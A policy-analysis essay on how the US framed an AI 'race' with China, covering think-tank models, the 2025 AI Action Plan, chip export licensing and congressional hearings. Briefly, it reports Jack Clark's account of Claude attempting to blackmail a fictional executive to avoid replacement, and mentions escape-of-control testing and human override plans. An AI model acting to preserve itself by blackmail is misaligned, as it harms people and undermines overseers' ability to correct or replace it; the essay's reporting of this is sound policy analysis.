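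He admits that people can always imagine an AGI clever enough to defeat each countermeasure, for example by brainwashing the enemy's generals. But he argues that nobody could safely trust any government, including their own, with such powers. He concludes that the rational response would be to stop the research everywhere, by force if necessary, and that racing to build it first would make little sense.

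Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear were unfounded. They also cite a comparison that likens people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't help the case for racing, because someone who can't say what a superintelligence would do also can't promise that it would win a war.

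Fearon makes a strong case against the idea that a lead of a few months would let one great power conquer another, but this is only part of the debate. He expects AGI to help terrorists make biological weapons and to make propaganda more effective. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that independently threaten people, which is what many opponents of racing worry about most.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, also doubt that being first would be decisive, because the best Chinese models are only months behind. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Jim Mitre works on AGI at RAND. They count five races between the United States and China:

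| Race | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|
| To innovate, which includes reaching AGI | Secure power, chips and talent for laboratories, and enforce export controls |
| To use AI in national security | Test frontier models early and develop applications with companies |
| To use AI across the economy | Subsidise AI and robots in industry, and retrain workers |
| To supply the world's AI infrastructure | Help to finance it in poorer countries |
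| To the bottom on safety, which both should avoid | Rehearse crises and cooperate narrowly with China |

They think the United States could win the first race and still lose the wider contest. Kahl went further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), which rejects the idea of "a single finish line and a single victor". His argument is stronger for AI that people have to fit into factories and armies one task at a time than for an AGI that could design the robots and reorganise the factories itself. With that kind of AGI, winning the first race would help a country win the next three.

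CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) supposes that AGI is imminent or already here. Its author, Jacob Stokes, argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would have to turn it into economic growth, military strength or influence over information, at a reasonable cost. The country could also lose power if it lost control of the system or if AGI disrupted its politics. Stokes recommends keeping American technology out of Chinese AI, talking to allies and to China about AGI, and softening AGI's effects on society.

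But Stokes also wants Washington to prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first, and to rehearse when and how it might stop China from getting it at all. The options he wants examined include military strikes on Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes based on what the centres might do later "the height of recklessness". Yet Stokes himself thinks AGI might bring only a modest advantage, which would be a poor reason to bomb a nuclear power. An exercise would do far less harm than a war, though, and might persuade officials never to launch a strike.

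### RAND's mathematical model

A simple game can represent much of this disagreement. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries that each choose a pace of development without knowing the other's choice. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. Exactly one country gets AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B.

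If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. A country whose rival goes slowly therefore gains this much by accelerating, before paying c:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B).

The RAND researchers supply no values, so this example uses the illustrative values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. Accelerating is then worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the danger is small and when it is large.

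| Who accelerates | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country | 74 | 44 |
| Only its rival | 26 | −4 |
| Both | 50 | 20 |

When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: both countries accelerate and get 50, though each would get 60 if both went slowly. When c is 40, a country whose rival goes slowly gets 60 by also going slowly and only 44 by accelerating. If its rival accelerates, it still does better by accelerating. Both countries going slowly and both accelerating are therefore stable outcomes, which makes this a coordination game.

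The result changes when c passes 24, but it also depends on the other numbers. If the country in second place could copy AGI quickly, B might be 70 instead of 20. Accelerating would then be worth only 9, and even the smaller danger would make restraint stable. Restraint would also be stable with the smaller danger if accelerating raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 60%. So if Kahl and Mitre are right that being first may not be decisive, countries could find it easier to cooperate even if AGI is not especially dangerous.

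The decision also depends on how much each country trusts the other. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than 24 ÷ c, where c is the cost. It needs to be more than 60% sure if the cost is 40, but only more than 10% sure if the cost is 240. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for the two countries to check on each other.

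Once a rival accelerates, however, c no longer affects the decision, because the country will bear it either way. Under the model, the country should then accelerate however great the danger. This result depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates all the danger by itself, which the researchers say later work could change. Two rushed projects plausibly create more danger than one. If the second raised c by more than 24, the country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. The argument that a rival will race anyway is therefore weaker than it appears in the basic model.

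The researchers also let the game continue over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each and smaller returns along the way. If c is 10, each country picks a pace and keeps to it, and the chance of AGI is 10% a round, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns a country at least 1.6 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, careful development must earn at least 14 more. Agreements would then be easier to keep while AGI seemed far off. But companies usually earn more by releasing products sooner, and early returns of that kind favour racing.

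The model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but real officials may not. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who feared falling behind China more than the technology itself recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The model also assumes that governments direct their companies, which is a poor description of the United States.

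### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two main assumptions behind the race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that a country that holds these assumptions should not race, because it would have to survive three dangers to win.

The first is war, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have good reason to attack the leading country's project while it still could. A rival that didn't understand what was at stake might not attack, but it would also have no reason to race. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but its size would make that very difficult. The rival might also hold off because it still thought it could win, but then the leader could not count on winning either.

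The second danger is losing control of the system. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. It could give a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, which would leave people the least time to test it. The third danger is that a successful project would give whoever controlled the system enormous power at home as well as abroad, probably after developing it in secret. An American project might therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

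If these dangers are large enough, winning a race is worse than not having one. Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. RAND's coordination game has the same structure. The argument is most effective against people who make the largest claims for superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI to bring a useful but temporary advantage can reject both assumptions and still want America ahead. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

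Their solution depends on verification, which they think is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, disagree. They argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into each country's commercial and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", which would agree on watermarks, special hardware or other ways to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Events in 2025 and 2026 support Vaynman and Volpe. American companies are building their largest training sites as commercial data centres, so inspectors could easily find the buildings but would struggle to know what was running inside.

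Some scholars disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is the period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage argues, by contrast, that fast competition makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but two governments that each fear the other is about to win have strong reasons for secrecy.

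In a paper from October 2026, Rendall and colleagues bring these objections together, arguing that a country that races might be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. They add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead and go to war, perhaps in a crisis over Taiwan. On loss of control, they cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. Such forecasts are little more than informed guesses, but they make it hard to assume that a race carries no risk.

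They recommend that the United States improve AI safety both alone and with others. Acting alone helps in the hardest case in RAND's model, where the rival refuses to hold back, because a country that can make its own systems safer without slowing down reduces the danger whatever its rival does. Safety measures that slow development still raise the problem Bostrom described in 2017.

### Use by officials

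In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. They thought most politicians simply wanted to stay ahead of China in technology. Policymakers have since discussed AGI directly, including at a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) covers. Their attendance shows interest in AGI, but not that they adopted a particular strategy for it.

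Some later decisions resemble the think tanks' advice. CNAS reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Kahl and Mitre had called for narrow cooperation with China the year before, but so had Jake Sullivan and many others. Stokes published his recommendation three months after the meeting. The Genesis Mission shares the SCSP's comparison with the Manhattan Project, which the USCC had made first, but it does not share the aim of acquiring AGI.

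## The AI Action Plan and the two meanings of winning

While think tanks debated how to win or prevent a race to AGI, the Trump administration promised to win a different race against China, for the largest share of the world's AI industry. Its decisions about selling chips to China are the best test of whether that was its real goal.

### The first weeks

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, he did so through a general order cancelling Biden's policies. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave three advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this, and told them to find and undo anything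 agencies had done under Biden's order that hindered that policy.

Trump's order doesn't name a rival or a threshold, or use the word "race". But when the three advisers finished the plan six months later, they wrote that the order had called on America to "retain dominance in this global race".

DeepSeek's R1 made the word harder to avoid. On 27 January American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, because a Chinese company seemed to have nearly matched the best American models for very little money. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at under $6 million, which left out the research behind it. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as saying that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive". Sacks also thought R1 proved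 Trump right to drop Biden's safety rules, since in his view China had none like them. Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules.

Trump called R1 a wake-up call, but he also called a cheaper way of building AI "a positive", according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). That would be an odd response from someone who expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the rest. But the remark was offhand, and he may have just liked the idea of spending less.

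Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Meyer that investors were reacting to the thought that a fast follower could capture many of the gains. If so, spending ten times as much to stay at the frontier would not be worth it. A country that can't stay ahead for long has more reason to compete for customers.

Vice President JD Vance competed for customers at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February, promising that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and that America would be the "partner of choice" for other countries (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Jake Sullivan had used almost the same phrase when he presented NSM-25. Vance broke with Biden over risk, saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

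Vance never mentioned AGI in his Paris speech (full text in lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). He compared AI to the steam engine and said that it would "never replace human beings", a promise that someone who expected AGI could not easily make.

### What the companies asked for

The first requests came from Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post on 21 January telling Trump that "America must win the AI war". In the accompanying letter, Wang asked for a review of gaps in existing regulation and for federal standards for testing AI. Less than two months later, he co-wrote the paper on deterring AI projects by sabotage.

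The White House then invited public comment on the coming plan and reported receiving more than 10,000 responses (White House, 2025). In OpenAI's response, Lehane (2025) told officials that American companies were approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan has the same target date, so pairing that date with the claim about AGI made an industrial target look like a deadline for AGI.

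Lehane used the race to argue for nearly everything OpenAI wanted. If Chinese developers could train on any data and American companies lost the right to use copyrighted work, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also used sales terms, writing that he wanted America to be "winning diffusion". He defined the total market as everywhere except China and its few allies, and singled out the part of that market that would prefer to build on democratic AI.

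Anthropic (2025) avoided the term AGI but made the more definite forecast. It told the White House that "powerful AI", Amodei's preferred term, could arrive by late 2026 or 2027, within Trump's term. It wanted export controls to slow China's development of such systems and give America a "durable lead". Its submission was closer to the full race framing than anything Trump's officials wrote that year, because it included a threshold, a rival, a large security benefit and a hope that the lead would last.

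| Request | Who asked | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic | Met, without Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 |
| Federal tests or testing standards for AI | All three | Met, but testing stays voluntary |
| Promotion of American AI abroad | OpenAI, Scale AI | Met |
| Faster adoption by federal agencies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Met |
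| Better protection of laboratories against theft | Anthropic | Met in general terms |
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI | Partly met, by steering federal money away from states with burdensome rules |
| Priority orders for turbines and transformers | OpenAI | Not included |
| Protection for training on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Not mentioned |
| A ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Anthropic | Not included |

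The companies got much of what they asked for, but mostly where the administration already agreed with them. Trump wanted faster permits before the companies wrote to him, and Lehane opened his letter with a quotation from Trump's own order. Requests that conflicted with what officials wanted are better evidence of the companies' influence, and Anthropic's request on the H20 chip failed. Anthropic welcomed the plan but regretted that it did not require developers to publish the results of their safety tests.

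### Reading the plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by declaring that the United States is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the next sentence, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the plan with Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

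Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio divided their recommendations into three pillars. The first, innovation, covers cutting regulation, supporting open models and getting companies and agencies to use AI. They wrote that the bottleneck was often large organisations' slowness to adopt AI, not a lack of good models. The second, infrastructure, covers data centres, chip factories and the power grid. The third, international diplomacy and security, combines selling American AI to allies with keeping advanced chips from adversaries.

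AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces all three pillars, and neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in them or in the introduction. The three officials did want America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", and they asked the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. These measures are sensible whether or not a government thinks AGI might be close.

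They gave safety research more room than Vance's speech suggested they would. They admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme on three problems:

- interpretability, or working out why a model produces what it does
- control, or keeping a model within limits even if it misbehaves
- robustness against people who try to trick it

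People in the AI safety community had worked on the first two for years, mainly because they feared losing control of advanced AI. The plan gives a military reason, which is that commanders can't rely on unpredictable systems where lives are at stake.

The officials also kept the government's testing office, the AI Safety Institute, which had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They wanted it to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Companies could still decline the tests. The plan's firmest safety rule would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) said that the agenda left safety behind. That's fair on regulation, but the plan supports safety research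 more than the headline implies.

### The four-part test

| Part | In the plan |
|---|---|
| Threshold | None |
| Rival | China, though the introduction mentions only "competitors" |
| Reward | Setting standards, and economic and military benefits |
| Lasting lead | An "enduring global alliance" built on American technology |

Because the plan sets no threshold for winning, the reward goes to the country with the largest AI ecosystem, whenever it gets there, and another country could later overtake it. The officials compared their race to the space race, but the comparison is poor because a ranking by ecosystem size has no finish line like the moon landing. Trump's foreword calls on the country to "achieve and maintain" dominance, which also implies that the country could lose it.

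The plan is weaker than its title, "Winning the Race", suggests. It consists of recommendations to agencies, so its legal force comes from separate orders. The government's website, *AI Action Plan*, lists three orders that Trump signed on the same day, covering permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in models that agencies buy. These orders are executive directives on the five levels of adoption, and they put into effect a race for market share.

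### Market share or AGI

In a statement released by the White House (2025), Rubio described victory as a world that "continues to run on American technology". Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, made this measurable, arguing that a country wins if most of the world's AI runs on its chips and models.

Their reasoning comes from the history of computing. Developers write software for the chips that most people own, which makes those chips more useful and attracts more buyers. The profits then pay for the next generation of chips. A country that falls behind in this cycle finds it hard to recover. Officials had watched China do something similar with telephone networks, where Huawei sold subsidised equipment around the world before Washington reacted.

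Sacks and Krishnan also denied that AGI was close. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, Sacks argued on X that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. He said that the leading models performed similarly, that companies kept overtaking each other, and that none had used its AI to get far ahead. Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had disproved.

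Sacks and Krishnan were too quick to call the matter settled. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expected a leader to pull away only after AI had taken over most AI research, so they too would have expected a close field in 2025. Since then, AI has done a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, which makes AGI look nearer than Krishnan thought. Sacks's other observation has held up better, since the best Chinese models were still close behind in 2026.

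People who think the first to AGI wins can reply to the market-share argument by saying that a country with AGI could design better chips and software than anyone else and then win the customers. They can add that having the customers doesn't guarantee AGI. Their reply assumes that AGI would work quickly enough to overturn an established market. Market share can also help a country reach AGI, because revenue from users pays for the computing clusters that might produce it. OpenAI could therefore use both arguments in one letter with little conflict between them.

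In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary on the plan, Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between announcing that America wants dominance and asking allies to build on its technology. Foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies. His colleague Caleb Withers added that Chinese open models were then ahead of American ones in both ability and use, so America was losing part of the race by Sacks's own measure, market share.

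In January 2026 Sacks was still warning that the country could "lose the AI race" through pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Public pessimism is a more obvious threat to a country that needs people to adopt AI and accept data centres than to a laboratory close to AGI.

### Chips for everyone else

The two meanings of winning conflict when China wants to buy American chips, because each sale adds to America's market share but also gives China more compute. Sales to other countries create a milder conflict, since buyers there might pass the chips on to China.

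In January 2025, a week before he left office, Biden issued a diffusion rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review.

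Anthropic wanted a lower threshold because a smuggler could split a large purchase among front companies. Ten of them could together have bought nearly 17,000 chips. Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and end the national limits.

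The Commerce Department scrapped the whole rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Trump toured the Gulf that week and announced large AI deals there. Janet Egan of CNAS saw this as a shift from restricting American technology to promoting it, after Biden's rule had angered allies. The decision fits the market-share view, since a country that can't buy enough American chips may turn to Huawei. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had wanted to keep the big clusters out of the Gulf.

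### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's limits on sales to China. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that Trump's officials went further than Biden in April 2025 by stopping H20 sales, then allowed them again three months later. Little more than a week after that reversal, they published the action plan, which recommends "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced compute.

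The H20 looks weak on paper, with about 15% of the H100's raw computing power. But raw power is not the main limit when a model generates text. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, so the speed depends on how fast it can read. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 about 3,350. For a model that takes up 80 gigabytes:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 80 = 50 tokens per second

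H100: 3,350 ÷ 80 ≈ 42 tokens per second

The H20 is therefore about 20% faster at this task when it serves one user. The advantage shrinks when a chip handles many requests at once, which takes more raw power. Anthropic pointed out that newer reasoning models generate long chains of text, both in use and during part of their training. Biden's officials had designed their limits around raw power, so the limits did not account for this.

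In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, in return for 25% of the revenue. He did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 licences faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter.

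By the end of May 2026 the department had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If all of the chips were that powerful, which overstates the total because some AMD models are weaker, they would provide:

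879,000 × 10^15 ≈ 9 × 10^20 operations per second.

That is nearly as much as one of the largest training systems of 2026, though the chips would go to several companies. At around $30,000 a chip, the US government's share would be about $6.6 billion.

Very few of the chips had reached China by July, when Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that his figure included Hong Kong. By then the obstacle was Beijing, which allowed imports only case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had American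 permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

In November 2026 Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the start of December, Washington was willing to allow the sales, but Beijing restricted them.

### Whether selling helps or harms the United States

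Supporters of the sales, including Sacks and Nvidia, argue that a ban hands Huawei the whole Chinese market. They say Huawei would use the profits to improve its chips and then sell them abroad, while Chinese developers learned to write software for its chips. They think it is better to sell China somewhat outdated American chips and keep its developers dependent on them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Treasury officials had made much the same argument against the 2022 controls.

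Opponents answer that China will try to replace American chips whatever Washington sells it, and that Chinese laboratories lack compute more than anything else. DeepSeek had said that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck. Sam Bresnick of CSET estimated in January 2025 that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, but he expected the gap between the two countries to grow as American companies installed newer chips. Selling chips to China would narrow that gap just as the controls were starting to work.

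The effect of selling Nvidia chips to China depends on how many chips Huawei can make. As a hypothetical example, if Chinese companies want two million AI chips a year and Huawei can make only 800,000, Nvidia could sell them 500,000 without taking any customers from Huawei, and all 500,000 would add to China's compute. If Huawei could make two million, the same sales would take a quarter of Huawei's market and add nothing to China's compute. In July 2025 Anthropic, citing testimony by Kessler and Lutnick, noted that Huawei was struggling with production volume. On that evidence, sales in 2025 would mostly have added to China's compute, and the argument for selling becomes stronger only as Huawei's output grows.

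Whether to sell chips to China also depends on when AGI arrives. China can use a chip as soon as it is installed, while any benefit from keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips takes years to appear. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2027 therefore has little reason to wait for that benefit, though selling might be reasonable for someone who expects decades of ordinary commercial competition.

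Trump's willingness to license the H200 is good evidence that he did not act on the belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. If he had believed this, $6.6 billion would have been a very low price for giving the only serious rival so much compute. He had other motives, including trade talks in which China could threaten to withhold rare earths, and he still refused to sell Blackwell chips. He seems to have thought a lead in compute was worth having but could be traded for other things.

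The same test applies to Beijing. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have taken every H200 it could get, but China's leaders kept most of them out. They may have feared hidden tracking or a sudden cut-off, and Chinese companies could still rent compute abroad. Their refusal also undermines the case for selling the chips, since Washington can't make Chinese developers depend on chips that their government won't let them buy.

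## Congress in 2025 and 2026: hearings and laws

At the main hearings of 2025 and 2026, most members of Congress who talked about "the AI race" meant a contest with China for the world's customers, as Trump's officials did. A few also talked about AGI or superintelligence, more often as a danger than as a prize. In December 2025 Congress passed a law that mentioned AGI, but only in ordering the Pentagon to plan for it.

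### Altman returns to the Senate

Ted Cruz opened the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing of 8 May 2025 by saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race". He later asked the witnesses how much a "heavy handed prior approval" process would hurt America's chances, and Sam Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, transcript, 2025). Fortune (2025) contrasted this answer with Altman's request to senators two years earlier for an agency to license the most powerful models.

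Brian Schatz, a Democrat, replied that nobody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked Altman whether companies could be left to regulate themselves. Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of rules that go too far as he had "learned more about how the world works".

Andy Kim, another Democrat, asked what the race was for. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78% of people live outside China and the United States. Altman agreed, saying "we want the whole world on the US stack."

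None of the first ten senators to question the witnesses used the term AGI (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Tim Sheehy came closest with a joke about the Terminator films. He also worried that someone other than a government might win the race, a concern closer to Bostrom's original picture of competing projects than to a contest with China.

In his written statement, Altman described AGI mainly as a prize and gave its dangers one short paragraph. He wrote that it could be "the most powerful tool ever created" and that he was confident the industry would reach it during Trump's term. He recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told Cruz's first AI hearing, in 2016, that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away.

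Altman's figures suggest that an AGI lead might not last long. He wrote that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it, so each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the cost. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If training costs fell equally fast, a country with a tenth of America's resources would reach each level only a year later. Altman would probably answer that a year matters a great deal, because he thinks each gain is worth far more than the one before.

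### The House China committee

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party took AGI more seriously at a hearing on 25 June 2025. The witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall, who had co-written the Gladstone report and by then worked for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank. The committee's full transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

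Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial dominance, "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The other was towards superintelligence, a race he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. He wanted America to win the commercial race outright. To prepare for superintelligence, he asked for a classified programme to test whether models could escape control, and for a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

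Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, saw the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a contest between countries. He said that "the first country to reach ASI will likely emerge as the superpower" of the century and would set the rules for everyone else. This meets all four parts of the test for AGI race framing, with China as the rival and a lead measured in decades. Like the USCC, Torres wanted the country to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He asked Clark whether the analogy was false. Clark said it partly was, because private companies had created frontier AI, but he agreed that the energy and compute should be in the United States.

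Fourteen members spoke at the hearing, and four of them used the terms AGI or superintelligence:

| Member | What they said | Prize or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat, Illinois) | AGI could become a "rogue AI army", and China was making an "all-out push to dominate" it | Danger, from the technology and from China |
| Neal Dunn (Republican, Florida) | Asked what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world" | Neither |
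| Ritchie Torres (Democrat, New York) | The first country to superintelligence would probably lead the century | Prize |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat, Hawaii) | Any country, including the United States, might lose control of its systems | Danger |

At the Senate's May 2023 hearing, Mazie Hirono had been the only one. The increase since then is small, and these members sit on a committee focused on China, so they don't represent Congress as a whole. Krishnamoorthi, who illustrated his point with a clip from *The Matrix*, was drafting a bill that would require AGI to be "aligned with human values". His claim that China was making an all-out push went beyond the public evidence about the Chinese state.

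Observers who worry about AGI were pleased. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a degree of awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. In the newsletter post *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi quoted the commentator Peter Wildeford calling it the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", but complained that members were still far too focused on beating China.

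Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to the argument behind the race, though he never used the term AGI. He asked how America could benefit from AI that does its own research while keeping China from getting the same ability, and what line China must not cross. Beall put the line at an AI that could "build its successors", the stage at which Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expected a leader to pull away. He said "the danger starts" there, and he wanted the government to test systems before they reached that point.

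Clark presented AGI as both a prize and a danger. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement". He told the members about an experiment in which his company's model, Claude, had tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Yet when Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk systems should face mandatory outside checks, Clark thought it was too early, because the government and companies first had to agree on the tests. In 2023, his colleague Dario Amodei had asked the Senate for mandatory testing.

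Members of both parties cited the race in support of causes they already favored. Krishnamoorthi used it to defend immigration and science funding, and Tokuda to oppose cuts at the agency that sets technical standards. Members who agreed that the race required more electricity disagreed about how to generate it. In May, Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had complained that 90% of America's new generating capacity was wind and solar, and asked whether this made the country less competitive. Torres used the same figure to argue that cutting clean-energy tax credits would be self-destructive in an arms race.

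### September 2025 and June 2026

On 10 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the AI Action Plan before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Ted Cruz called the race "existential to the future of the American economy" and asked whether America could beat China without help from Congress. Kratsios replied, "We must certainly work together" (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, hearing transcript, 2026).

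Neither of them mentioned AGI in that exchange or in their opening statements. Ted Budd, who chaired the hearing, asked what would happen if other countries did not adopt American technology. Kratsios feared that they would build their applications on "adversary models, running on adversary chips". He was worried about losing customers, whereas someone who thought AGI was a year or two away would presumably have had a more serious fear.

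Cruz presented his Sandbox Act at the hearing. It would let companies ask for a two-year waiver from federal rules that obstruct their AI products. Tammy Baldwin, the senior Democrat, cited competition with other countries in objecting to the administration's cancellation of research grants, including $8.9 billion at the National Institutes of Health.

The Senate Banking Committee discussed the AI race on 11 June 2026. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports bipartisan support for keeping the US lead. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the United States could not let China "gain a technological edge". Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said the leading nation would "set the terms of the world's economy" and hold the military high ground. Banks named a rival and a large reward, but no threshold for winning the race. Neither senator's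 remark treated AGI as a prize or a danger, whereas Torres had spoken a year earlier of a race to superintelligence.

### AGI in the defence act

On 31 July 2025 a senator introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 2604*, 2025). In the compromise defence bill that House and Senate negotiators published in December, the committee was called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). Trump signed the defence bill on 18 December.

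AGI disappeared from the committee's title but occurs four times in the text, which is reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Congress gave the committee these main tasks:

- write a policy for adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or reach AGI
- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from frontier models to chips modelled on the brain
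- assess what adversaries are doing, including any pursuit of AGI
- plan how people would keep control of advanced AI and override it
- develop defences against an adversary that uses AGI

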